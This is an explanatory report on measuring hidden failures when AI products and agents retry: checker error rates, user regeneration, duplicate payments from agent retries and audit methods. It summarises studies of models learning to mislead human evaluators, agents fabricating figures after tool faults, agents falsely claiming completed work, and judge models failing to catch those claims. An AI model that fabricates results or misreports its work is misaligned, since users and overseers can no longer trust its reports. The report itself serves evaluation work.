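Another option is to require several checkers to agree. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that if their errors are independent, each extra checker multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is correct by $a/b$. On a hard task in the example product, the odds before any check are 1 to 9. With $a$ at 100% and $b$ at 20%, each checker multiplies them by 5:

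| Checkers that must all accept | Odds of being correct | Wrong share of accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.56 to 1 | 64% |
| Two | 2.8 to 1 | 26% |
| Three | 13.9 to 1 | 7% |

Real checkers often make the same mistakes as each other, so the true benefit is smaller. Iyengar compared a single call to a randomly chosen AI judge with the majority vote of nine such calls. On competition mathematics problems, the vote raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. Adding votes reinforces the majority verdict, and for many of the wrong answers that verdict was to accept. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the vote reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. With 64 candidate answers per question, it raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points. Extra votes make accepted answers more reliable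 only if they lower the ratio $b/a$, which a team can measure on a small graded sample before adding them.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, a system that combines the scores of many reward models and AI judges, giving more weight to the better ones. In the paper's experiments, the best and worst of them differed by up to 37.5 percentage points in how often they picked a correct answer, so a plain average wastes much of the information in their scores.

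Weaver estimates each checker's accuracy from how often each pair of checkers agrees, so it needs few graded answers. If the checkers' errors are independent, two accurate checkers will agree more often than two poor ones, and the agreement rates for all pairs are enough to work out the individual accuracies. The method also needs an estimate of how often the answers are correct, and the researchers graded about 1% of the data to get it.

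Weaver selected a correct answer from Llama 3.3 70B's responses 87.7% of the time on average across several benchmarks. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report an improvement of 14.5% over using the model's first answer. Running dozens of checkers on every candidate takes a lot of computing, so they trained one small model to imitate the combined score. It kept 98.7% of the accuracy and cut the computing needed for checking by up to 99.97%.

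Even with Weaver, developers need to test the checker on their product's own tasks. Using the researchers' published scores for answers from a slightly older Llama model, Iyengar found that the combined score picked a correct answer for 86–93% of the competition mathematics problems. On GPQA, the figure was about 43%, compared with 46–49% for a single call to one AI judge.

### Stopping early or checking retries more strictly

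A team that can't improve its checker can limit the number of retries. The right limit depends on how much harm a hidden failure does, as in the calculation with $c$ above, but the team needs its own figures for each attempt.

If the team has many tasks and a fixed budget, it can use the saved attempts on new tasks. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best way to solve as many problems as possible is to put each failure at the back of the queue and retry it only after trying all the others. This holds for an imperfect checker too, as long as its false acceptance and false rejection rates add up to less than 100%. In the example product, the 176 second attempts give 45 correct results and 26 hidden failures. The same number of first attempts on new tasks would give 137 correct results and 8 hidden failures. Leaving retries until last works well for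 a backlog of bugs, but it is less helpful in a chat window, where the user wants an answer to their own question.

A product can also keep the retries but check their results more strictly. Iyengar calculated the best pass mark for an AI judge of bug fixes. With one attempt per bug, using the judge lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct fixes and there were no other attempts to replace them. It was best to use no check for one attempt, a lenient check for two, and a stricter check for four or more. Iyengar scored a hidden failure as no worse than an unresolved bug, so a team that worries more about hidden failures should use the strict check with fewer attempts.

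In the example product, a stricter check on retries could reduce hidden failures with little extra checking. Suppose a second checker, also with a $b$ of 20% and with independent errors, has to approve any answer that the first one accepts after a retry. Over three attempts, hidden failures would fall from 89 to 54 per 1,000 tasks, correct results would rise slightly from 836 to 839, and unresolved tasks would rise from 75 to 108. The second checker would review only about 107 answers, because it could skip the 824 that the first checker accepted on the first attempt. The benefit would be smaller if the two checkers tended to make the same mistakes.

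### Auditing accepted answers by attempt number

All these decisions require knowing how many of the answers accepted on each attempt are wrong. A team can find out by grading a random sample of accepted answers from each attempt number with a stricter check than the product uses.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a good model for such an audit, although its subject is how to select training data. The researchers had Qwen3-8B write up to eight answers to each mathematics problem, and software accepted those whose final result matched the answer key. They sorted the problems by how many attempts it took to get at least one accepted and one rejected answer. Three mathematicians with PhDs then graded 100 accepted answers from each group without knowing which group each came from. Two AI judges graded 1,000 from each group.

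| Attempts needed | Wrong, according to mathematicians | According to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | According to Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

The mathematicians found more wrong answers in the groups that needed more attempts, and the difference between 28% and 49% is too large to be chance. Every accepted answer matched the key, including the ones they judged wrong. Most of the examples in the paper reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and in one case the key was incomplete. The first group leaves out problems that the model solved on both of its first two attempts, so 28% is probably higher than the rate for all first attempts.

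Both AI judges found the same trend but reported at most about half as many errors as the mathematicians did. A team that audits with an AI judge should therefore have people grade part of the same sample, or it will report too few hidden failures.

The sample should contain enough answers from the later attempts. The example product would accept about 9,250 answers for every 10,000 tasks, only about 300 of them on a third attempt. A simple random sample of 600 would include about 20 of those. Grading 200 from each attempt works better, and a typical result would be:

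| Accepted on | Accepted answers | Graded | Found wrong | Estimated hidden failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 8,240 | 200 | 11 | 453 |
| Second attempt | 710 | 200 | 74 | 263 |
| Third attempt | 303 | 200 | 123 | 186 |

The estimate is 902 hidden failures in 10,000 tasks, close to the true figure of 889. It could be off by about 270 either way. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the first row, where each wrong answer in the sample represents 41 in the product. A team that mainly wants the total should grade more first attempts.

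Of the 1,013 answers accepted after at least one retry, 449 (44%) were wrong. This share is the most useful figure for judging the retries themselves. For every 100 visible failures that retries appear to fix, about 44 become hidden failures.

The team can find out why the wrong share rises by also grading some rejected answers. For each attempt number, they can estimate $b$ by dividing the number of wrong answers the checker accepted by the total number of wrong answers. If $b$ stays the same while the wrong share rises, as in the example product, the wrong share is rising because the remaining tasks are harder, and fewer retries or a stricter check would help. If $b$ rises too, later wrong answers are getting past the checker more easily, perhaps because the model has seen the tests or a person checking the answers has become less careful. The team should then look at what the model or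 the person sees between attempts. They can also use rejected answers that turn out to be correct to estimate $a$.

If agents write their own tests, a team can measure those tests in the same way. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) is a benchmark for this, with 619 programming tasks and correct and wrong fixes for them. It measures the share of correct fixes that an agent's tests accept, $a$, and the share of wrong fixes they reject, $1-b$.

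The stricter check needs proof that its verdicts are right. For code, *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a good standard. Models from two families judge each fix that passed the tests, and a verdict of "incorrect" must come with a short program that demonstrates the error. The researchers run this program on the original code, the reference fix and the fix under review. They confirmed 484 wrong fixes this way. For another 172, both models judged the fix wrong but no program proved it, so the researchers labelled these "undetermined". An audit can treat such cases like unclear attempts in a log and report the share of wrong fixes with and without counting them as wrong.

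The confirmed errors can also help improve the product's own tests, but only to a point. The same researchers wrote 493 new tests, which caught 264 of the 484 wrong fixes. For most of the tasks they couldn't improve, the reference fix was the only correct one that had passed the tests, so they had no other correct fix to show that a new test wasn't too strict.

Once the team has a strict check it trusts, it can keep running that check on some of the product's answers after the audit. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) studies systems that decide, for each answer, whether to rely on a cheap check or run a strict one. It measures how many wrong answers these systems accept, how many correct answers they reject and how often they use the strict check. Answers accepted after a retry are a sensible place to start, since they are few and the most likely to be wrong.

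## What users catch and miss when they decide to regenerate

In a chat window, the user is usually the one who checks the answer. Users reject an answer when something about it looks wrong to them, so the share of wrong answers they accept depends heavily on the kind of error.

### Errors that are easy to see

Users need no outside knowledge to reject a refusal, a paragraph where they asked for a table, or a cheerful condolence letter. *WildFeedback* (2024) sorts the complaints people type to chatbots into categories that include ignored requests, too little detail and the wrong style.

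Broken code is nearly as easy to catch, because running it exposes the fault. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a user whose agent reported changing code to fix a display error. The user rebuilt the program, tried it and found it "broken still". Sometimes users rely on evidence from outside the chat. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a student tells ChatGPT that it must be wrong because a friend scored 84 out of 100.

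Refusals may cause fewer complaints than expected. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sampled responses from two public collections of conversations and found that fewer than 3% were refusals, which were no more common before a complaint than elsewhere. But they looked only at typed messages, and a user who meets a refusal may press the regenerate button or leave without typing.

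Users often react to the problems they notice. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai from April and May 2026. A model found some friction in 49.7% of them, and in 78.7% of those the user actively tried to recover. Users copied answers unchanged in 13% of conversations with the highest stakes, compared with 21% of those with the lowest. They rejected the output outright in only 1–2% of conversations. These figures don't measure how many errors users caught, because an error that nobody notices causes no friction.

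### Errors that look like good answers

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots, using questions from popular Google searches. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have made a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

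The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. NPR covered the test in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web interface.

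A voter could hardly detect these errors, because a wrong registration deadline looks just like a correct one. The voter could check the election office's website, but someone who planned to do that would have little reason to ask a chatbot first.

The same test also found failures that anyone would notice. For a set of voting questions in three states, 14% of the English answers and 32% of the Spanish ones were a refusal, an error message or no answer. A product that tracked retries would probably count many of these failures but almost none of the wrong dates. Its Spanish version would look much worse than its English one, even if the English one gave more wrong dates.

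Omissions are at least as hard to notice. In *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, Nix (2026) reports that a separate study found nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers incomplete or outdated. If an answer explains how to vote by post but leaves out the witness signature that the state requires, the instructions still look complete to the reader.

People have even less reason to regenerate an answer that flatters them by agreeing with them. Some do notice the flattery, and *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) collects advice from Reddit users who distrust ChatGPT's agreeableness. They rewrite their standing instructions, explain their reasoning and judgements instead of giving direct instructions, open a temporary chat or ask a second chatbot. Most of these methods change the model's input. Regenerating keeps the input the same, so if one answer flatters the user, the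 next probably will too.

### Experiments on accepting wrong answers

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured how often a wrong assistant changes people's minds. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and general facts, and then discussed five of them with an assistant. The researchers had instructed the assistant which answer to argue for. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others didn't. The table shows how often the assistant persuaded them:

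| | Assistant that was always right | Assistant that was always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

People who got no feedback did not learn to distrust the assistant that was always wrong. Most chatbot users are in the same position, since they rarely find out soon afterwards whether an answer was correct.

People were easiest to persuade when they were unsure. In the first experiment, the last conversation was about a question the participant had little confidence in answering. The assistant that was always wrong persuaded 61% of its participants in that conversation, although feedback had just shown them four mistakes in a row. Across all the groups in that experiment, average confidence on the last question rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy fell from 51% to 47%. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

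These figures don't estimate $b$, the false acceptance rate, for an ordinary chatbot. The assistant was trying to persuade participants and was allowed to make things up. On the other hand, participants had already committed to an answer, while many chatbot users don't have one.

An older experiment comes closer to measuring $b$. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people a model's answer and asked whether it was right. One group had three minutes to check an answer about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens. Another had ten minutes to check a program and could run it on test cases of their own. The researchers did this before and after RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains a model to produce outputs that people approve of, usually by way of a second model that predicts their approval. The table shows the share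 of wrong outputs that people accepted:

| Task and training signal | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests as a stand-in for approval | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were more convincing but hardly more accurate. Their wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test a participant wrote.

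In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with Wen and colleagues' training. The software had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained, and the reward model was given none of the story. The model could therefore earn a higher reward only by sounding more persuasive. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll fixed these faults and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% in the one setting they tested, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the part with human participants. Wen and colleagues argue that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation, but their paper didn't mention this limitation.

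The critique does not undermine the human measurements. Even before the disputed training, people with the story in front of them and a few minutes accepted 41–47% of the wrong answers. It remains doubtful whether ordinary RLHF raises that rate. Chandna and colleagues think the risk is plausible and note that production systems have misled people after companies optimised them for feedback from users rather than paid annotators.

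### Rerolling an honest "I don't know"

Suppose a user asks what year a small local bridge opened, and the model has no reliable information. In 80% of attempts it replies "I don't know", in 18% it gives a wrong year, and in 2% it happens to give the right one. A user who asks once has an 18% chance of getting a wrong year. A user who regenerates up to four times, stopping at the first year that appears, has a 61% chance of getting a wrong year and a 7% chance of getting the right one.

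"I don't know" was the most accurate answer the model could have given, but the user rejected it because it was useless to them. A dashboard shows the share of users left without an answer falling from 80% to 33%.

Rerolling isn't always a mistake, since models are sometimes too cautious. Suppose that on half of all questions the model does know the answer, and gives it in 60% of attempts, with 30% "I don't know" and 10% wrong. The other half are like the bridge. The user can't tell which kind they have asked, but the earlier replies contain a clue:

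| Replies before the first definite answer | Chance that the definite answer is wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| One "I don't know" | 47% |
| Two | 65% |

Each "I don't know" makes it more likely that the model can't answer the question. A chat window that replaces the old reply with the new one removes that clue. A product could preserve it with a line under the new answer, such as "two earlier attempts gave no answer". This matters most for the users in Jones and colleagues' last conversation, who had little idea of the answer but ended up confident.

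### What happened when Chai trained on retries

The companion app Chai is the best-documented case of a company using retries to choose what its users see. Irvine and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a user would regenerate a response. They labeled a response bad if the user had regenerated it and good otherwise. The chatbot then wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the app showed the one that the reward model scored highest.

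They compared this with the same chatbot without a reward model in a 30-day experiment on new users. They also tested a reward model that predicted whether the conversation would continue, and one that combined both goals:

| What the reward model predicted | Retry rate | Users still active on day 30 | Conversation length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user won't retry | −7.9% | +24.7% | +3.6% |
| The conversation will continue | −8.7% | +12.1% | +23.6% |
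| Both | −8.2% | +30.3% | +16.8% |

These are all relative changes, and Irvine and colleagues don't give the retry rate itself, so a fall of 7.9% could mean from 10% to 9.2% or from 40% to 36.8%. The three retry rates fell by almost the same amount, while the gains in retention ranged from 12% to 30%, so fewer retries can't be the whole reason people stayed. The retry rates also leave out the three candidates per message that the software discarded.

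Nobody graded the replies for correctness, which is reasonable for an app where people chat with invented characters. The same training label would be risky in a product that answers factual questions. It would count a false date as good if the user believed it, and an "I don't know" as bad if the user regenerated it. A reward model trained on those labels could learn to prefer the false date.

### Why fewer retries may not mean fewer errors

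The retry rate measures how many outputs users reject, and users can reject fewer outputs because the model makes fewer errors or because they notice fewer of them. Take the example product with a $b$ of 20%, and suppose for now that users regenerate every answer they recognise as wrong and no others. Per 1,000 first attempts, a 7.9% fall in retries could come about in either of these ways:

| | Before | The model improves | Errors become more convincing |
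|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 780 | 797 | 780 |
| Wrong and regenerated | 176 | 162 | 162 |
| Wrong but accepted | 44 | 41 | 58 |

In the last column, the model is no more accurate than before, but its wrong answers are harder to spot, with $b$ rising from 20% to 26%, and hidden failures have grown by a third. The retry rate is the same in both cases, so only grading can distinguish them. Retries can also fall because a redesign made the button harder to find, or because users have given up on it.

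Other signals from users have similar problems. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) chose among 20 candidate replies from Meta's BlenderBot by predicting how the user would react. When they chose the reply most likely to get a response, the share of controversial messages rose from 17% to 24.5%, and human judges liked the replies no better than the originals. When they chose the reply most likely to get a joyful response of at least five words, the share fell to 8.5%, and judges preferred the replies to the originals.

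Written feedback contains more information than a click, but Liu and colleagues found that it is also a noisy training signal. Users often praised a model for complying with a request it should have refused. The researchers also used complaints to produce improved answers, and training a model on those answers improved its results on a test of short questions but not on one of longer, more complex questions. In conversations that the researchers had labelled completely by hand, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback.

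Complaining didn't reliably get users a better answer either. In one of the two collections, an automatic scorer that took the complaint into account rated the original model's second answer higher than its first in only 58% of cases.

### Estimating users' false acceptance rate

There is little direct evidence about how people use regenerate buttons. Irvine et al. recorded clicks but not whether the answers were correct. Jones et al. and Wen et al. knew which answers were correct, but their participants had no regenerate button. Liu et al. and Shao et al. studied the text of conversations. There appears to be no published study that compares clicks on "regenerate" with expert grades of the same answers, so nobody outside AI companies can say what share of wrong answers a typical user regenerates.

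A company with complete logs can measure this for its own product:

1. Take the first output for each task over a fixed period and sort the outputs into kept and discarded. Put those with no evidence either way in a third group.
2. Draw a random sample from each group.
3. Mix the samples and remove every sign of what the user did.
4. Have experts grade each output against reliable sources, without a tight time limit. Two should grade each one independently, and a third should settle disagreements.
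5. Record the kind of error, with refusals and "I don't know" in a category of their own.
6. Scale the results up to the full groups.

Experts need the extra time because they can be fooled in the same way as users when they hurry. Wen and colleagues warn that developers, including themselves, may miss convincing errors when they spot-check a few examples.

Here is what the review might find for 10,000 first outputs of the example product. For realism, suppose users also regenerate 5% of the correct answers because they want another version.

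| First outputs | Number | Graded | Found wrong | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 7,850 | 400 | 22 | 432 |
| Discarded | 2,150 | 400 | 327 | 1,758 |

This gives an estimated false acceptance rate of

$$b \approx \frac{432}{432+1{,}758} \approx 20\%$$

The margin of error is about 6 or 7 percentage points, and nearly all of it comes from the kept sample, where the experts found only 22 errors. Splitting the same 800 reviews into 700 kept outputs and 100 discarded ones would reduce it to about 5 points. A few heavy users could still dominate the sample, so the team should take at most one output from each user or treat each user's outputs as a cluster.

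Measuring how well users spot errors requires checking both the outputs they kept and the ones they discarded. Of the kept outputs, 5.5% are wrong, but that rate could be low because users are good at spotting errors or because there were few errors to spot. The discarded outputs don't include any of the errors users missed, since users kept those.

Refusals can make users look more observant than they are, because noticing one takes no skill. Suppose 800 of the 1,758 discarded failures were refusals or "I don't know", and users kept none of those. Users would then have kept 432 of the 1,390 false or faulty answers, so $b$ for those answers would be 31%. The team should calculate $b$ separately for each kind of error, with larger samples for the rare ones. If users catch 95% of broken code and 10% of wrong dates, the average describes neither, and it will change whenever people start asking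 for more dates and less code.

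## Measuring retries inside an agent's loop

An agent on a long job makes many tool calls, and some fail. It usually repeats the failed call or finds another way within the same run. That run counts as one attempt at the user's task, so failure rates per attempt and per task don't show what happened inside it. Evaluators also need to count the failed calls, record how the agent responded, and check whether any failed call changed something in the outside world.

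### One task with two failed calls

Suppose a user asks an agent to charge a customer $400 for an invoice and then email the accounts team.

| Call | Response | What really happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the customer | Error: database locked | Nothing |
| 2. Look up the customer again | Customer found | Nothing changed |
| 3. Charge $400 | Timeout | The request was still in progress |
| 4. List recent charges | No charge found | The first charge had not gone through yet |
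| 5. Charge $400 again | Success | The customer paid $400 |
| 6. Email the accounts team | Success | The team got the email |

The agent reports that the job is complete. Shortly afterwards, the request from call 3 also goes through, and the customer has paid $800.

Two of the six calls returned an error, and both times a repeat seemed to fix it. A dashboard would show two errors, two recoveries and one finished task. But the attempt failed, because the user wanted one charge and the agent made two. Nobody noticed, so it is a hidden failure. Repeating the lookup was necessary and harmless, but repeating the charge caused the failure, even though the agent had checked first.

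### Passing and lasting faults

A locked database is usually a temporary fault, so retrying the call can work. A missing file or denied permission is a lasting fault, and the same call will keep failing until somebody fixes the problem. The error message doesn't always show which kind of fault occurred. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a test of agents under simulated faults, lists two kinds of rate limit: an ordinary one that a retry can get past, and one caused by a suspended account.

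Each failed repeat is evidence that the fault is a lasting one. Suppose half of all faults are passing, and a repeat fixes a passing fault half the time:

| Failed repeats so far | Chance that the fault is passing | Chance that the next repeat works |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25% |
| One | 33% | 17% |
| Two | 20% | 10% |
| Three | 11% | 6% |

This is the same selection effect that leaves mostly hard tasks for later attempts. It is also a reason to count faults as well as failed calls. An agent that requests a missing file eleven times has eleven failed calls but only one fault.

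Nobody seems to have good figures for how common each kind is in normal use. For *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) collected problem reports from 1,774 public projects that connect tools to agents. Of the failures they could classify, 91.3% were permanent, 8.0% came and went in bursts, and 0.75% were brief. The true share of brief faults must be higher, because people rarely report an error that disappears on the second try, a bias the paper acknowledges.

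Iannillo and colleagues then injected faults in those proportions into 450 runs by two open models. Between 88% and 97% of the runs still finished, depending on the model and the software around it, compared with 95–100% without faults. But the average task-completion score, which another model assigned, fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Most of that drop came from runs that finished, so an evaluator who counted only crashes and timeouts would have missed it.

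A low retry count is not always a good sign, because agents can also give up too early. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of coding agents, made tools fail for just two calls. Ten of 816 runs escalated the problem instead of carrying on, and nine of those ten used the same model.

### When an abandoned attempt has already done something

Unlike regenerating a chat answer, retrying an agent's task can leave behind effects of the abandoned attempt, such as a changed file, or a sent message or payment that the retry can't undo. These effects should be counted in the results even if a later attempt succeeds. Evaluators can remove leftover files by resetting the environment between test runs, but a live product usually has no such reset.

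Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often agents repeat an action that had already worked. The test used six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, and recorded every effect in a ledger that the agents couldn't see. An extra charge counted as a duplicate even if the agent refunded it later. For the six strongest of the nine models, the results depended on what had happened to the first request:

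| First request | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Took effect, but the confirmation got lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| Took effect, but the server reported a failure | Server error | 8% |
| Took effect 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56% |
| Reached the service twice | Success | 74% |

These models nearly always checked before repeating an action. Checking works when only the confirmation is missing, but it can't detect a request that is still in progress. Li proves that checking can't solve this problem without a known limit on how long a request may take. While waiting, the agent can't tell a request that will never go through from one that will go through later. An agent that always finishes the job must eventually resend a request that will never go through, so it will also resend one that is slow enough, and both copies will then take effect.

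Waiting before checking helps if the delay is short. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of runs right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even software that waited an hour got only 84% right.

The better remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. When every service accepted keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%, because the agents used them without being told to. In the late-request tests, none of the 432 repeats that reused the original key caused a duplicate. Most of the remaining duplicates came from runs where the first request had no key.

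*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds the key from the agent's ID, the type of action, its contents and a time window. Software should save that key and reuse it, because recalculating it could give a different result if the agent has reworded an email or the time window has changed.

In Li's tests, the share of runs that did everything exactly once fell from 72% to 50% when software automatically resent timed-out requests before the model saw the error. Agents were also poor at reporting duplicates, and said the task was complete in 90% of the runs that had one. Grading only the final result would have missed the duplicates too. In the same comparison, without automatic retries, four models got the required work done in practically every run, but only 59–79% of their runs did it exactly once.

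A retry can also turn out well by luck, so *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) grades the decision separately from its outcome. A retry is justified only if a key makes it safe or there is proof that the first request never ran. An agent that resends a payment without either has made a bad decision, even if the customer pays only once. One model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called a second, unneeded key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". A team should therefore test its agents with the exact tool descriptions the product uses.

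To find these effects later, the software should write down an action before sending it, and then compare its log with the records of the service that received the request. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, names four problems that this comparison can reveal:

| Problem | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Duplicate effect | The action took effect more than once |
| Lost effect | The log records success, but nothing happened |
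| Orphaned effect | The action took effect, but the log has no final record of it |
| Ambiguous outcome | The software can't determine whether the action took effect |

Xu deliberately caused crashes and repeated deliveries. Three simpler designs each produced duplicates in 117 of 200 cases, while a design with advance records, keys and a check afterwards produced none. Without the check, there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 cases where the software crashed just after acting, it could not determine whether the action had happened. The full design handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one, a slowdown that is easier to justify for payments than for reading files.

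### Do repeated calls lead to made-up answers?

An agent whose calls keep failing might eventually invent an answer. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested this with RetryRealistic, a set of 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server. They ran four agents with nine types of fault, for 2,100 faulted runs in total. A model graded each final answer against the known solution as correct, fabricated (stating wrong or unsupported values as fact) or an honest failure.

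| Agent | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |

In one case, a faulty tool returned only half the rows of a sales file. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, but the correct figure was $48,750.

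The next table covers the lasting faults and sorts the runs by how often the agent repeated a call that had visibly failed:

| Repeats | Runs | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 1,322 | 45.1% | 34.3% | 20.7% |
| 2 | 84 | 19.0% | 69.0% | 11.9% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 10.9% | 82.2% | 7.0% |

Fabrication falls by two thirds as the number of repeats increases, whereas it should rise if repeated failure pushed agents into inventing answers. This is evidence against the simple claim that retries cause hidden failures. It doesn't contradict the unit-test results described earlier, where retries produced many wrong programs that passed, because each of those retries produced a new program that might pass the tests despite being wrong. An agent that asks again for a forbidden file gets another refusal, which contains nothing to mistake for an answer.

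The table doesn't show that retries prevent fabrication either, because the type of fault affects both columns. A truncated file arrives without an error message, so the agent sees no failure to retry. These runs mostly fall in the first row, and they have the highest fabrication rate of any fault, 38.3%. A refused permission is obvious, so agents repeat the call more often, and they are also unlikely to mistake the refusal for data.

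If all 324 runs with truncated data are in the first row, removing them lowers that row's fabrication rate from 20.7% to about 15%. Among runs where the tool refused access, the fabrication rate was 11–15% regardless of how often the agent repeated the call.

A team could isolate the effect of retries by giving agents the same faults and randomly assigning the number of repeats allowed. Kaynar and colleagues ran a similar controlled experiment, but varied the content of the faulty response instead of the number of repeats. At the same point in the same tasks, agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result, 19.8% after an empty one and 16.0% after a message that the data was unavailable, so misleading data does cause fabrication. The experiment doesn't show whether asking for the data again would help, because agents repeated the faulty call more than once in only 55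 of the 609 runs with misleading data.

The same study tested a stronger model as a monitor, along with code that checked the agent's figures against the tool results. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% for truncated data. A total calculated from half the rows agrees with the rows the agent received, so the check finds nothing wrong. Telling the agent not to make things up didn't help with truncated data. If the tool reported how many rows the full file contains, the agent could at least compare that number with the number of rows it received.

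### Measuring the result before claiming success

An agent that decides when it has finished is checking its own work. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) tested how reliable that decision is when agents design mechanical parts. Four models wrote code for 13 parts, such as flanges and brackets, and software measured the results against the specification. A hidden failure was a valid part that the agent declared finished even though it failed at least one measurement.

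With a single attempt and no feedback, the agents claimed success in 153 of 156 cases, and 22 of the 156 (14.1%) were hidden failures. In a second setup, the agents could revise their code after seeing the part's measurements, and the software accepted a claim of completion only after the agent had seen measurements of the final version. Hidden failures fell to 5 of 156 (3.2%). The agents never saw the grader's verdict, so they had to compare the measurements with the specification themselves.

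The second setup added both feedback and a rule, so the researchers also tested the feedback alone. The agents still got measurements, but they could change the code and declare it finished in the same message, without seeing measurements of the final part.

| | Single attempt | Feedback without the rule | Feedback with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden failures | 14.1% | 9.0% | 3.2% |
| Completion claims that were correct | 64.1% | 67.6% | 96.0% |
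| Correct parts | 64.1% | 64.1% | 77.6% |

The difference between 9.0% and 3.2% could be due to chance (p = 0.056), but the rise in correct claims from 67.6% to 96.0% could not. Half of the runs without the rule took place three months later than the others, which slightly weakens the comparison. Feedback seems to help mainly when the agent has to look at it before declaring success.

However, the rule can't make an agent draw the right conclusion. One agent designed a bushing whose hole stopped halfway through. It noted from the measurement that the hole was half the required length, but declared the part finished anyway.

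The absolute rates depend on a small set of tasks. Thirteen of the study's 31 hidden failures came from one bracket whose description had two reasonable readings. Without that bracket, the rate was still lower with the rule (1.4%) than for single attempts (11.1%). The setup with the rule used about 13 times as many input tokens as a single attempt.

### False claims of success

Outside this kind of controlled test, false claims are common among failed runs. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 simulated customer service runs by eight families of models. In the airline and retail tasks, 45–48% of failed runs ended with the agent saying that it had done something it hadn't, such as issuing a refund. Across all runs, the figure was about 6%.

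In telephone support tasks, only 3% of failures involved a false claim. The simulated customer could check the result, for example by looking at the phone, which may have exposed some errors before the conversation ended. Only one set of tasks gave the customer this ability, so other differences could also explain the low rate.

The figure was 75.8% for coding agents in a second benchmark, AppWorld. It covers only failed runs with a recorded verdict, from agents that sometimes reported failure. Two other types of agent recorded success every time they finished, so their verdicts could not distinguish success from failure.

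Models that read the transcripts were poor at detecting false claims of success in the customer service runs. Advani tried five judge models with several prompts and measured the results by AUROC, which here is the chance that the judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. No judge scored above 0.65 on these runs, even when it could read the full task specification. The judges treated confident closing messages as evidence of success, but false claims contain the same kind of language.

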